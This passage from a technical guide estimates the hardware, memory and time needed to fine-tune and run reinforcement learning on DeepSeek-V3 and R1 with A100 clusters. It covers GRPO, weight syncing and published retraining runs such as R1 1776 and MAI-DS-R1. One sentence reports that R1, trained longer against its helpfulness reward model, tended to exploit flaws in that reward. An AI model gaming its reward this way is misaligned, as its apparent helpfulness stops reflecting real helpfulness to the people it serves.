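or about 17 hours. DeepSeek made two to three passes, which would take 33 to 50 hours on this cluster. (Its reinforcement learning for R1 took far more computing.) The table gives the time for one pass with other cluster sizes and utilisations.

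| A100s | MFU 10% | MFU 20% | MFU 30% | MFU 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.5 days | 2.8 days | 44 hours | 33 hours |
| 128 | 2.8 days | 33 hours | 22 hours | 17 hours |
| 256 | 33 hours | 17 hours | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 512 | 17 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |

Even at low utilization, 64 A100s would finish one pass over the training data within a week, so computing time is not much of an obstacle to supervised fine-tuning once the model fits in memory.

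The formula is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in attention. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 250 billion operations per token for V3, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The difference matches V3's dimensions. Each of its 61 layers has 128 attention heads, with keys of 192 numbers and values of 128. In a sequence of $s$ tokens, a token looks back at $s/2$ others on average, which adds

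$$3 \times 61 \times 2 \times 128 \times (192 + 128) \times \frac{s}{2} \approx 7.5\ \text{million} \times s$$

operations per token. The 3 covers the forward and backward passes. For the 4,096-token sequences in V3's pretraining, this is 31 billion, which brings the total to 253 billion.

At R1's average length, attention adds about 18%, so a pass would take nearly 20 hours instead of 17. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because long examples add more time than short ones save. For sequences of 32,768 tokens, attention adds 246 billion operations per token and more than doubles the work, so fine-tuning on very long reasoning chains would take about twice the time in the table.

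### What utilisation to expect

In *SLAI T-Rex*, a Shenzhen team (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did full-parameter post-training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Optimization raised MFU from 11.67% with an open-source recipe to 34.22%. At those rates, 256 A100s would take 28 hours and 10 hours, respectively, to train V3 on R1's data for one epoch.

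Communication took 52% of the processors' working time in a profile of the run. Tensor and data parallelism caused nearly half of the communication time, and transfers between pipeline stages more than a third. Expert all-to-all caused only 14.5%, because the Ascend system has very fast links between its processors. That share would be much higher on an A100 cluster with experts spread across nodes connected by InfiniBand.

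Several of their changes would also help on A100s. They halved the degree of tensor parallelism in the attention layers, and divided the pipeline more finely to reduce idle time. They also rewrote slow operations and merged long chains of small ones. Many of these operations belong to V4's new attention design, so V3 would gain less from the last two changes.

They also kept optimizer states in host memory, but ran the AdamW update on the accelerators rather than the CPUs. While an accelerator updates one block of parameters, the system fetches the next block and writes back the previous one. On the 12-node A100 cluster, with 7 billion parameters per GPU, each GPU would transfer 84 GB in each direction, which takes about 3.4 seconds over PCIe if the GPUs don't slow each other down. Updating on the CPUs would take about 12 seconds.

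*SLAI T-Rex* is good evidence that a first attempt with public software can run at only a third of the achievable speed. It is weaker evidence about the exact MFU on A100s, because it used different processors and a different network. DeepSeek's A100 cluster reached roughly 24% to 32% MFU with a much smaller MoE model, so 20% for V3 looks cautious but not unreasonable for a competent team with one network card per GPU.

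### Earlier runs with large dense models

Developers began training very large dense models on A100s years before V3. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM from scratch on 384 A100s of 80 GB, processing 366 billion tokens in just under four months. By the formula above, the run's MFU was about a third, counting time lost to interruptions.

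BigScience then used 288 A100s to fine-tune all of BLOOM's weights on 2.09 billion tokens, producing BLOOMZ, a version that follows instructions. Each token needs nearly five times as much arithmetic in BLOOM as in V3, so the run took more than twice the computation of one pass of R1's supervised data through V3. Each node had four 100-gigabit network links, a quarter of the network bandwidth of a DGX A100.

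In August 2024 the US company Nous Research released Hermes 3 405B, a full-parameter fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The company trained it on 128 H100s. A dense model of this size needs 60% as much memory as DeepSeek-V3 for weights, gradients and optimizer states, but 11 times as much arithmetic per token.

These runs show that research groups could manage full-parameter training on hundreds of GPUs before DeepSeek released V3. They provide little evidence about expert traffic, which dense models don't have. Training V3 on an A100 cluster requires more memory and more complicated software than BigScience needed, but less computing time for the same amount of text.

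### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Two companies released retrained versions of R1 within three months of its publication. The original model often avoids questions that are politically sensitive in China, or gives the Chinese government's position. Perplexity, a US AI search company, released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025 to change this. Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1 in April.

Perplexity trained on 40,000 multilingual prompts and, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, has not disclosed where the answers came from. Microsoft used more than ten times as much data. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lists about 350,000 examples on topics that R1 blocked and 110,000 examples covering safety and requests a model should decline. The safety examples came from Tulu 3, a public training dataset.

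#### Tests of the two models

Perplexity tested *R1 1776* with more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. On the model card, Perplexity reports that mathematics and reasoning performance stayed on par with R1, and concludes that the retraining had no impact on core reasoning abilities.

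Microsoft compared R1, R1 1776 and its own MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, covering topics that R1 had blocked. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of the prompts and R1 1776 to 99.1%. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 responded 2.2 times as often as R1, which implies a rate of about 45% for R1. They also had a language model rate how well the answers addressed the questions. MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as R1 and 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. They describe R1 1776's answers as factual but sometimes formulaic and less relevant.

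Microsoft found that its model performed about as well as R1 and slightly better than R1 1776 on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The biggest gap was on a Chinese-language version of a school mathematics test, where Microsoft reports a "significant regression" in R1 1776. This conflicts with Perplexity's conclusion that reasoning was unaffected. A loss in one language may not have been visible in Perplexity's average results, and training on a narrow set of prompts could plausibly cause such a loss. But Microsoft was testing a competitor's model, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

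Microsoft measured harmful output with 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models comply with requests they should refuse. A separate classifier checked both the reasoning and the final answers. MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as R1, and also did better than R1 1776. The 110,000 safety examples probably explain much of this. Full retraining can make a model stricter in one area and more open in another.

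#### How much computing they needed

Neither company has published its number of training tokens, so any estimate has to assume an average example length. Microsoft used R1 to generate the reasoning and answers for both of its datasets, according to its catalogue entry *MAI DS R1*, so R1's own average of 5,355 tokens is a reasonable upper estimate. But mathematics and code account for most of that length. The general questions in R1's data average only 1,420 tokens, and questions about politics or history are probably closer to that.

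The table gives the time for one pass through the data with 20% MFU.

| Model and assumed length | Training tokens | 64 A100s | 256 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776, 1,420 tokens | 57 million | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |
| R1 1776, 5,355 tokens | 214 million | 3.3 hours | 50 minutes |
| MAI-DS-R1, 1,420 tokens | 650 million | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| MAI-DS-R1, 5,355 tokens | 2.5 billion | 38 hours | 9.5 hours |

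A modest A100 cluster could thus have trained both models, even with several passes over the data. For R1 1776, preparing the data, setting up the software and testing the result must have taken much longer than the training. Microsoft's schedule was also short, since Microsoft (2025), in a data summary for its model, dates its first use of the training data to March 2025, at most seven weeks before the release.

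#### What the releases prove

Perplexity's model card and Microsoft's announcement, model card and data summary don't specify the hardware or whether training changed every weight. Both companies published all 671 billion weights in BF16, but they could have done so after training only an adapter and adding it to the original weights.

Perplexity used Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 framework, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. Microsoft's acknowledgements include Olatunji Ruwase, a co-inventor of ZeRO-Offload, which suggests that the team may have used DeepSpeed. Both frameworks can train either all the weights or an adapter.

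The published weights could provide better evidence. If a developer trained an adapter of rank 16, subtracting the original weights from the new ones should leave a difference with only 16 strong directions in each matrix, plus rounding noise. Full-parameter training would normally change many more directions. Very small updates could be hard to distinguish from the noise, so the test might be inconclusive for some matrices.

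Until someone runs such a test or the companies disclose their methods, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 show only that organisations other than DeepSeek could change R1's behaviour within weeks while keeping most of its abilities, not that doing so required full-parameter training or used A100s. The case for A100s rests on the guide's documented H100 runs and the memory and time estimates.

### Later retrainings

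The US start-up Deep Cogito did more than change R1's answers on certain topics. It started from DeepSeek's base model and did the post-training itself, according to its *Introducing Cogito v2.1*. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry lists the base model as DeepSeek-V3-Base and the result as a 671-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence.

An earlier version already beat R1 in Deep Cogito's own tests and matched R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated model, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The company adds in *Cogito v2 Preview* that it had not yet used as much computing as post-training usually needs. "Post-training" can mean either adapter or full-parameter training, so these results are evidence of what an outside company can achieve with DeepSeek's base model, but not of the hardware required.

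Working with Zhejiang University, Huawei retrained R1 in the opposite direction from Perplexity, producing DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it called "nearly 100% successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Baptista reported for Reuters that the training used 1,000 Ascend chips. That is far more than a run the size of MAI-DS-R1 needs, so the number probably reflects the cluster Huawei had available, or a larger training programme, rather than the minimum needed.

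Full-parameter recipes for such models now exist outside Nvidia's software. MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework, offers one for V3. HPC-AI says training an adapter takes at least 24 H100s, nearly ten times less hardware than before. This implies roughly 240 GPUs for the larger setup, close to the 256 in ScienceOne-AI's cluster.

The V4-Pro run in *SLAI T-Rex* is the clearest later case, because the team states that it trained every weight. The Shenzhen government, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, said the run used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The article expressed doubt about the announcement because it included no benchmarks or efficiency figures. The technical report provides both, including profiles of individual operations, which makes the claim much more credible.

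The team specialized V4-Pro in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things such as deliveries and work schedules. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's average score on four tests from 70.2% to 76.7%. Adding a stage of training on documents from the field before fine-tuning raised the average further, to 77.3%. Scores on general tests mostly held steady or improved.

The same team also fine-tuned the smaller V4-Flash on eight nodes with a total of 128 Ascend processors. Each processor has 64 GB of memory, for 8.2 TB in all, about as much as 13 nodes of 80 GB A100s. The run completed 800 steps without a numerical failure.

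More data did not reliably improve V4-Flash. On OptiBench, one of the four tests, the original model scored 63.3%. It scored 62.7% after training on 10,000 generated examples and 58.7% after 50,000. The team then corrected errors in the smaller set and added short explanations of the modelling steps, which raised the score to 64.2%.

In the comparison that followed, the supervised stage ran for 220 steps, each with 128 sequences of at most 8,192 tokens. At 20% MFU, 256 A100s would take less than an hour to train V3 on that many tokens.

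## How reinforcement learning uses a cluster

In reinforcement learning, the cluster has to generate the training text during the run, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses text that already exists. The model generates this text one token at a time, which usually takes longer than training on it. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at over 70% of the running time when the model uses tools over several turns.

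### One step of the loop

1. Generation servers, which hold a copy of the current weights, write several answers to each prompt.
2. A program or another model scores each answer.
3. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than the other answers to the same prompt.
4. The trainer computes gradients and updates the weights.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generation servers.

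According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 16 answers per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. Each round of generation produced 8,192 answers. The trainer split them into 16 batches and made one update per batch, so the servers needed new weights only once every 16 updates.

For mathematics, DeepSeek's software compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. This scoring takes time but no GPU memory, and DeepSeek ran it while the GPUs did other work. Judging helpfulness required a reward model with R1's architecture, which adds another 671 billion parameters to store. A run on mathematics or code alone doesn't need the reward model.

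### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rare successes count for more:

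| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the GPU time spent on them. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) therefore stopped sampling a prompt once the model always solved it.

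Training then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $q$ for a prompt and $o_i$ for one of its answers. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and generated answers. $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability the current model assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability assigned by the model that generated it. Their ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and changes as $\theta$ is updated.

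The clip function limits how much one batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good answer stops adding to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. DeepSeek used a looser limit, $\varepsilon = 10$, in R1's first RL stage, because a low value cut off the gradients of too many tokens.

The last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the model close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

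$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models agree on an answer and positive otherwise.

#### Which models have to be in memory

PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, also trains a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so for V3 it would double the 12.1 TB needed for weights, gradients and optimizer states. GRPO needs no value model because it uses the group's average reward as its baseline. DeepSeek also says that the final reward is hard to predict partway through a long reasoning chain, because the model often revises what it wrote earlier. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter MoE model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably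 worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well.

The reference model is needed only if $\beta$ is above zero. It has no gradients or optimizer states, so it adds only its weights, which take 1.34 TB in BF16 and can stay in host memory between uses. Its forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic of an update. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. THUDM's *DeepSeek R1 with 128xH100*, a recipe for the slime framework from a Tsinghua University group, sets $\beta$ to zero, but slime still loads the reference model unless the user removes one option.

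### Generation on A100s

A generation server needs the weights but no gradients or optimizer states. One BF16 copy of V3 takes 1.34 TB, slightly more than the 1.28 TB in two nodes of 80 GB cards, so the server needs at least three nodes. Four are more practical, because 256 experts divide evenly among 32 GPUs but not among 24. With 40 GB cards, the server needs at least five nodes.

The remaining memory limits how many answers the servers can generate at once. For each answer in progress, the servers keep a cache of attention data for all earlier tokens. V3 compresses this to 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 70 KB per token in total in BF16, so an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 2.3 GB. Four nodes have about 1.2 TB left after loading the weights, enough for roughly 500 answers of that length. The real number is lower because the software duplicates some attention weights or cache entries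 across GPUs.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast the cluster can generate answers. To add one token to every answer, the GPUs must read all the weights used by at least one of those tokens. With 64 answers in progress and tokens routed evenly across experts, that already includes 87% of the experts. Reading all 1.34 TB of weights takes 32 A100s 21 milliseconds, so each answer grows by at most 48 tokens per second, and an answer of 32,768 tokens takes at least 11 minutes. When caches fill the rest of the memory, reading both weights and caches takes 39 milliseconds per token.

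The same GPUs could at peak do the arithmetic for about 2,800 tokens in 21 milliseconds, excluding attention, but they have memory for only about 500 long answers at a time. **Generation therefore leaves most of an A100's arithmetic units idle.** Attention over long answers may be an exception, because V3 does about 240 operations for each byte of its compressed cache, and an A100 can do only 153 in the time it takes to read a byte.

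An H100 has 3.2 times the arithmetic rate of an A100 but only 1.6 times the memory bandwidth, so the A100 is at less of a disadvantage in generation than in training.

If the experts are spread over four nodes, the network between the nodes also affects speed. With 500 answers in progress, a standard all-to-all exchange adds about 6 milliseconds per token if each GPU has its own 200-gigabit network card, and about 50 if eight GPUs share one. Splitting the layers across nodes instead avoids this traffic, but the GPUs then have to read their weights separately for each group of answers passing through the pipeline, which reduces throughput.

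DeepSeek used V3's extra prediction module to speed up generation. The module drafts a token ahead, and the main model checks it while computing the next one, so reading the weights once can produce more than one token.

Storing the weights as 8-bit integers, which the A100 can multiply, can halve the memory they need. V3 then takes 671 GB, which fits in two nodes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-bit integer version of R1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. That test ran on Huawei's Ascend 910, so it supports the number format but is little evidence of speed on an A100. In RL, the trainer would have to convert the weights again before each transfer, and the generated answers would come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

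### The update

Updating the weights takes compute and optimizer memory, as in supervised fine-tuning. The main difference is that answer lengths vary much more in reinforcement learning. According to NVIDIA, the longest sequence in an RL batch may have 128,000 tokens or more, while the average is often a quarter to half of the maximum.

Answers vary in length, which makes it hard to keep all GPUs equally busy. Two batches with the same number of tokens can take very different times, because the computation for attention grows with the square of sequence length. NVIDIA recommends sorting batches by the sum of squared lengths, so that GPUs working at the same time have similar loads. Its software can also vary the number of GPUs that share a sequence, so that GPUs processing short answers can skip the communication that long ones need.

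### Sending the new weights

On a well-connected cluster, the weight transfer is quick. The table shows how long it takes to send V3 in BF16 to one group of four generation nodes. The last column assumes that the trainer sends only the changed weights and that this update is 2.4% of the full size. Jiang and colleagues measured that share for a 120-billion-parameter model when 3% of its values changed. The column excludes the time needed to find the changes.

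| Connection | All weights | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 200 Gb/s cards per node | 1.7 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| One 200 Gb/s card per node | 13 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| A single 200 Gb/s link | 54 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| A single 20 Gb/s link | 9 minutes | 13 seconds |
| A single 1 Gb/s link | 3 hours | 4 minutes |

Sending only the changes reduces traffic because most RL updates are too small to alter a weight's BF16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) both report cutting traffic about 100-fold while giving the servers exactly the same weights as a full transfer.

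In *NeMo-DCR*, the trainer keeps a copy of the weights it last sent and compares the new weights with that copy. For most changed values, it sends a pattern showing which bits to flip. These patterns are mostly zeros and compress well. If a transfer fails halfway, the trainer resends the new values in full, because flipping a bit twice would restore the old value. The comparison copy stays in host memory and would take about 1.4 TB for V3.

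Jiang and colleagues compared sending a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon data-centre regions with sending only the changed values. The full model took 87.5 minutes and the changes took 2.5 to 5 minutes, even though the test changed 3% to 5% of the values, more than real updates did. Because finding the changes also takes time, sending the full model is faster above about 200 gigabits per second with 32 training GPUs. An A100 cluster with InfiniBand can therefore usually send the full model.

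It also helps to send the weights over a slow link only once. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test in which generation ran in a second data centre. When all the GPUs fetched the weights directly, each waited 7.8 seconds. When one copy of the model fetched them and the others copied from it locally, only the two GPUs holding that copy waited, for 2.5 seconds.

### Sharing GPUs or separating the stages

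Training and generation can take turns on the same GPUs. DeepSeek did this for R1, moving each stage's model to host memory or disk when the stage ended. THUDM's recipe also alternates the two, training on all 128 GPUs and generating in two groups of 64. On 256 A100s, moving all 12.1 TB of training state over PCIe would take about 2 seconds each way, which is negligible next to minutes of generation.

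Sharing GPUs between the two stages requires the fewest GPUs but a lot of host memory. THUDM reports using 1.4 to 1.5 TB of host memory per node when the optimizer is kept there. The master weights and averages account for only about 0.5 TB of that, and copies of the model stored there while the other stage runs probably explain part of the rest. A DGX A100 with 2 TB of host memory has enough.

Separating the stages requires at least three or four nodes for generation on top of the minimum for training, but it lets both stages run at the same time, each on hardware that suits it. Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3, an MoE model with 106 billion parameters, on H200s this way. They got the best throughput with 16 nodes for training and 44 for generation.

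### Asynchronous training and stale answers

If the trainer waits for every answer, the longest one determines how long it waits. *Part II* (2025), a paper on a system called ROLL Flash, points out that most servers have little left to do while the last answers finish, and that adding GPUs hardly helps. A single answer can't use the extra computing power because the model has to finish each token before starting the next.

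Asynchronous training avoids the wait. The servers start new answers with the weights they have while the trainer is still working on the previous batch. The answers are then slightly stale, because an older version of the model wrote them. Systems usually limit this. If $v$ is the number of a model version, *DORA* (2026) gives the condition as

$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

where $w_i$ are the weights that wrote answer $i$ and $K$ is the largest allowed lag.

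INTELLECT-3's servers switch to new weights in the middle of an answer. One answer can then contain text from several versions of the model, and the system discards any answer with text from more than eight. Without these mid-answer updates, a training step took more than twice as long.

Stale answers can harm learning because they show what an older model did well or badly. The ratio $\rho_i$ corrects for this, but the correction becomes noisy or hits the clipping limit as the older and current models diverge. A lag of one step seems safe. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly identical reward curves with and without this lag, although over only 30 iterations on an 8-billion-parameter model.

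Larger lags are riskier. When *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a lag of one step, the model scored about 73% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The score was about 67% with a lag of up to two steps and 63% with up to four. AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gap is about three problems. On a bigger test, Math500, the larger lags lowered the score by less than two points.

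The algorithm also matters. In early tests with a lag limit of eight, Senghaas and colleagues saw rewards collapse under the GSPO algorithm. Their final run used a different algorithm with the same limit and was still improving when it ended.

### Generation on older or distant GPUs

Once the stages are separate, the generation servers don't have to be near the trainer, because they receive new weights once per round and send back text. Even 8,192 answers of 32,768 tokens each come to about 1 GB. Expert traffic and gradients, which need InfiniBand, stay inside each site.

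Li and colleagues trained on H800s and generated responses on H800s and two cheaper types of chip, in separate clusters linked at 20 gigabits per second. One of the cheaper chips, the A910X, has specifications close to an A100's, with 313 TFLOPS and 1,935 GB/s of memory bandwidth. They list it at $0.67 an hour, against $2.00 for an H800, so it offers 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800.

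CadenceRL moves long answers, which benefit most from extra bandwidth, to the H800s and gives the cheaper chips many short ones. This raised throughput by up to 48% and cut the time for the slowest answers by up to 64% compared with the best alternative. Specifications did not fully predict speed, since a chip with less than half the A910X's bandwidth generated text faster at short lengths. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes a scheduler that automatically assigns GPU types to training or generation while keeping staleness within a limit.

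Ruan and colleagues trained on H100s in the United States and generated responses on A100s in Canada, connected by an ordinary link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. For an 8-billion-parameter model, sending only the changed weights reduced each transfer from 15.6 GB to 202 MB, and the smaller transfer took 2.9 seconds. Throughput was within 9% of their estimate for a single data centre with a fast network.

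Their largest model had 14 billion parameters and fitted on one A100. They expected DeepSeek-V3 to benefit even more but didn't have enough GPUs to test it. A copy of V3 needs three or four nodes connected by a fast network. A remote A100 cluster of that size could therefore generate answers for a V3 run, but scattered single servers could not, at least with 16-bit weights.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a US software company, describes a production RL run with GPUs in three regions. Ruan and colleagues give the model's size as 1.04 trillion parameters. The run used much newer GPUs, but it shows that a long RL run can continue when generation servers in one place fail.

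### When training and generation disagree

Training and generation usually run on different software. The two programs order and round calculations differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical. In effect, the learning algorithm then trains on answers written by another model. Senghaas and colleagues found that this could crash a run after several days.

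The problem is worse in MoE models because the gating step makes a hard choice between experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. The layer's output then changes abruptly, which can alter the choices in later layers. V3 makes such a choice in 58 layers. Because it picks groups of experts first, a rounding difference in a near-tie between groups can replace several experts at once.

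INTELLECT-3 ignores the worst mismatches. For each token, the trainer divides its own probability by the generation server's. It excludes tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5 from the update, and it drops a whole answer if any token's ratio is below 0.00001. This also protects against very stale answers, but it doesn't remove the cause of the mismatch.

Router replay addresses the cause more directly. The generation server records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones. For V3, the server records 8 expert numbers in each of 58 layers, or about half a kilobyte per token. NVIDIA supports router replay in its library and cites evidence that it makes training more consistent.

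Matching the number formats used in generation and training also helps. Composer 2's servers generate in a 4-bit format, so Cursor's trainer uses the same format for its forward pass and a more precise one for the backward pass. When Cursor used a faster, approximate division for the 4-bit conversion, training diverged after about a hundred steps.

A100 owners can more simply use BF16 for both training and generation. This avoids the precision mismatch in THUDM's recipe, which trains in BF16 and generates in FP8, but it requires twice as much memory for generation. The A100 also runs FP16 at the same speed as BF16, and some studies found FP16 more stable for RL. FP16 is the same size as BF16 but keeps three more binary digits, so rounding differences are smaller. However, it covers a much narrower range of values, so the trainer has to scale up the loss to keep small gradients from rounding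 to zero.

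## Published reinforcement-learning runs and what they imply for A100 clusters

DeepSeek has published the cost of R1's reinforcement learning on H800s. Nobody appears to have published a comparable run on A100s or A800s, so any estimate for those chips has to start from DeepSeek's figures and smaller runs on other hardware.

### What DeepSeek's runs cost

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a trial model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. This took 512 H800s about 198 hours. R1 took roughly another 80 hours on the same GPUs. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these totals, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

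| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the supervised data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5% of what V3's original training took, but far more than supervised fine-tuning needs. One pass of R1's supervised data through V3 would take about 4,300 GPU-hours on A100s at 20% MFU.

DeepSeek used A100s only for preparatory trials on a 30-billion-parameter model. When those went well, it moved to the full-size model and the H800s.

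DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. It generated the answers in 650 rounds of 8,192, and each round, including its 16 updates, took 18 minutes on average. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and scores and answer lengths jumped.

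Someone who starts from R1's published weights doesn't have to repeat any of this. R1's 41,000 GPU-hours are a better guide to an ambitious run, and a narrow one could be much shorter. The last stage of R1's reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used its reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. When trained with these reward models for more steps, the model tended to exploit flaws in the helpfulness reward.

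### Two open recipes

verl is an open-source framework for reinforcement learning. Its developers ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H20s, the smallest cluster they list for this model, with all optimizer states in host memory. Answers averaged 1,960 tokens. According to verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* (2025), a step took 1,700 seconds, of which generation took 1,050, or 62%. The run used 66 GB of memory per GPU and 1,500 GB of host memory per node, and MFU was 19%.

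The documentation doesn't give the number of answers per step, but the other figures put an upper limit on it. At 19% MFU, 96 H20s could process at most 8 million tokens in the 650 seconds left after generation. That is about 4,000 answers, and the actual number is probably lower because those 650 seconds also include other work.

verl recommends these layouts for H20s with 96 GB:

| GPUs | Nodes | Pipeline stages | GPUs sharing a layer's experts | Optimizer in host memory |
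|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 12 | 12 | 8 | all |
| 128 | 16 | 16 | 8 | half |
| 256 | 32 | 16 | 8 | none |
| 512 | 64 | 16 | 32 | none |

In the first three, each node holds all the experts of its layers. This layout suits A100 clusters with few network cards, and the 12-node version closely matches the earlier example with 96 A100s. An earlier version of verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* described only a 512-GPU setup, so the minimum fell to less than a fifth of that as the software improved.

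Some of the layouts may not work unchanged on 80 GB cards. At 18 bytes per parameter, the 128-GPU and 256-GPU versions both put about 68 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer states on each GPU. This leaves 28 GB for activations on an H20 but only 12 GB on an A100, so an A100 run would probably have to move more of the optimizer states to host memory.

The other recipe is the R1 example for slime, which uses 128 H100s, keeps the optimizer in host memory and allows answers of up to 32,000 tokens. THUDM splits the model into four pipeline stages and spreads each layer's experts over 32 GPUs. Each of the two generation groups works on up to 1,024 answers at once. The recipe gives no step times.

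The slime layout should also fit in the memory of 128 A100s with 80 GB each. With the optimizer in host memory, weights and gradients take about 37 GB per GPU during training. Generating in BF16 instead of FP8 increases the weights from about 10 to 21 GB per GPU, which leaves less room for the attention cache. The cluster's owner would also have to replace DeepEP, which the recipe uses for both training and generation. A port of THUDM's example to vLLM, another generation program, already runs generation without DeepEP but still uses it for training.

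Host memory may be the harder requirement, since both recipes need about 1.5 TB per node, more than many A100 servers have.

### What the H20 run implies for A100s

An H20 has less than half the BF16 throughput of an A100, and verl ran reinforcement learning on V3 using H20s without 8-bit weights. The run therefore shows that this training needs neither FP8 units nor a high arithmetic rate. It is weaker evidence about generation speed on A100s, because an H20 has about twice the memory bandwidth of an A100 and 20% more memory.

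If memory bandwidth alone set the H20s' generation time, the same generation would take 2,060 seconds on 96 A100s, compared with 1,050 on the H20s. The other 650 seconds of the step would fall to about 310 if they were spent entirely on arithmetic, and would stay at 650 if none of that work ran faster on the A100s. A step would take about 2,400 to 2,700 seconds, 40% to 60% longer than on the H20s, and 100 steps would take about three days. The generation estimate is pessimistic because the H20's slow arithmetic also limits its generation speed when many answers are in progress.

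verl gives no rewards or test scores for this benchmark, so it is evidence that the loop runs at a certain speed, not that the model improved.

### Runs on Ascend processors

Like the A100, Huawei's Ascend processors from this period lack FP8 units, so runs on them are the closest published test of full-size reinforcement learning without FP8. In *MindSpeed RL*, Feng, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the 671-billion-parameter model on 384 Ascend processors with 128 GB of memory each. The aim, according to MindSpeed RL's *DeepSeek-R1-Zero-671B*, was to reproduce R1-Zero's results in mathematics, starting from DeepSeek's base model.

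Each of the 100 iterations used 384 prompts with 32 answers per prompt, and answers could have up to 2,048 tokens. The reward rose steadily. Feng and colleagues report 200 to 250 tokens per second per processor, using the formula

$$T = \frac{G \cdot N \cdot (PL + SL)}{ND \cdot t}$$

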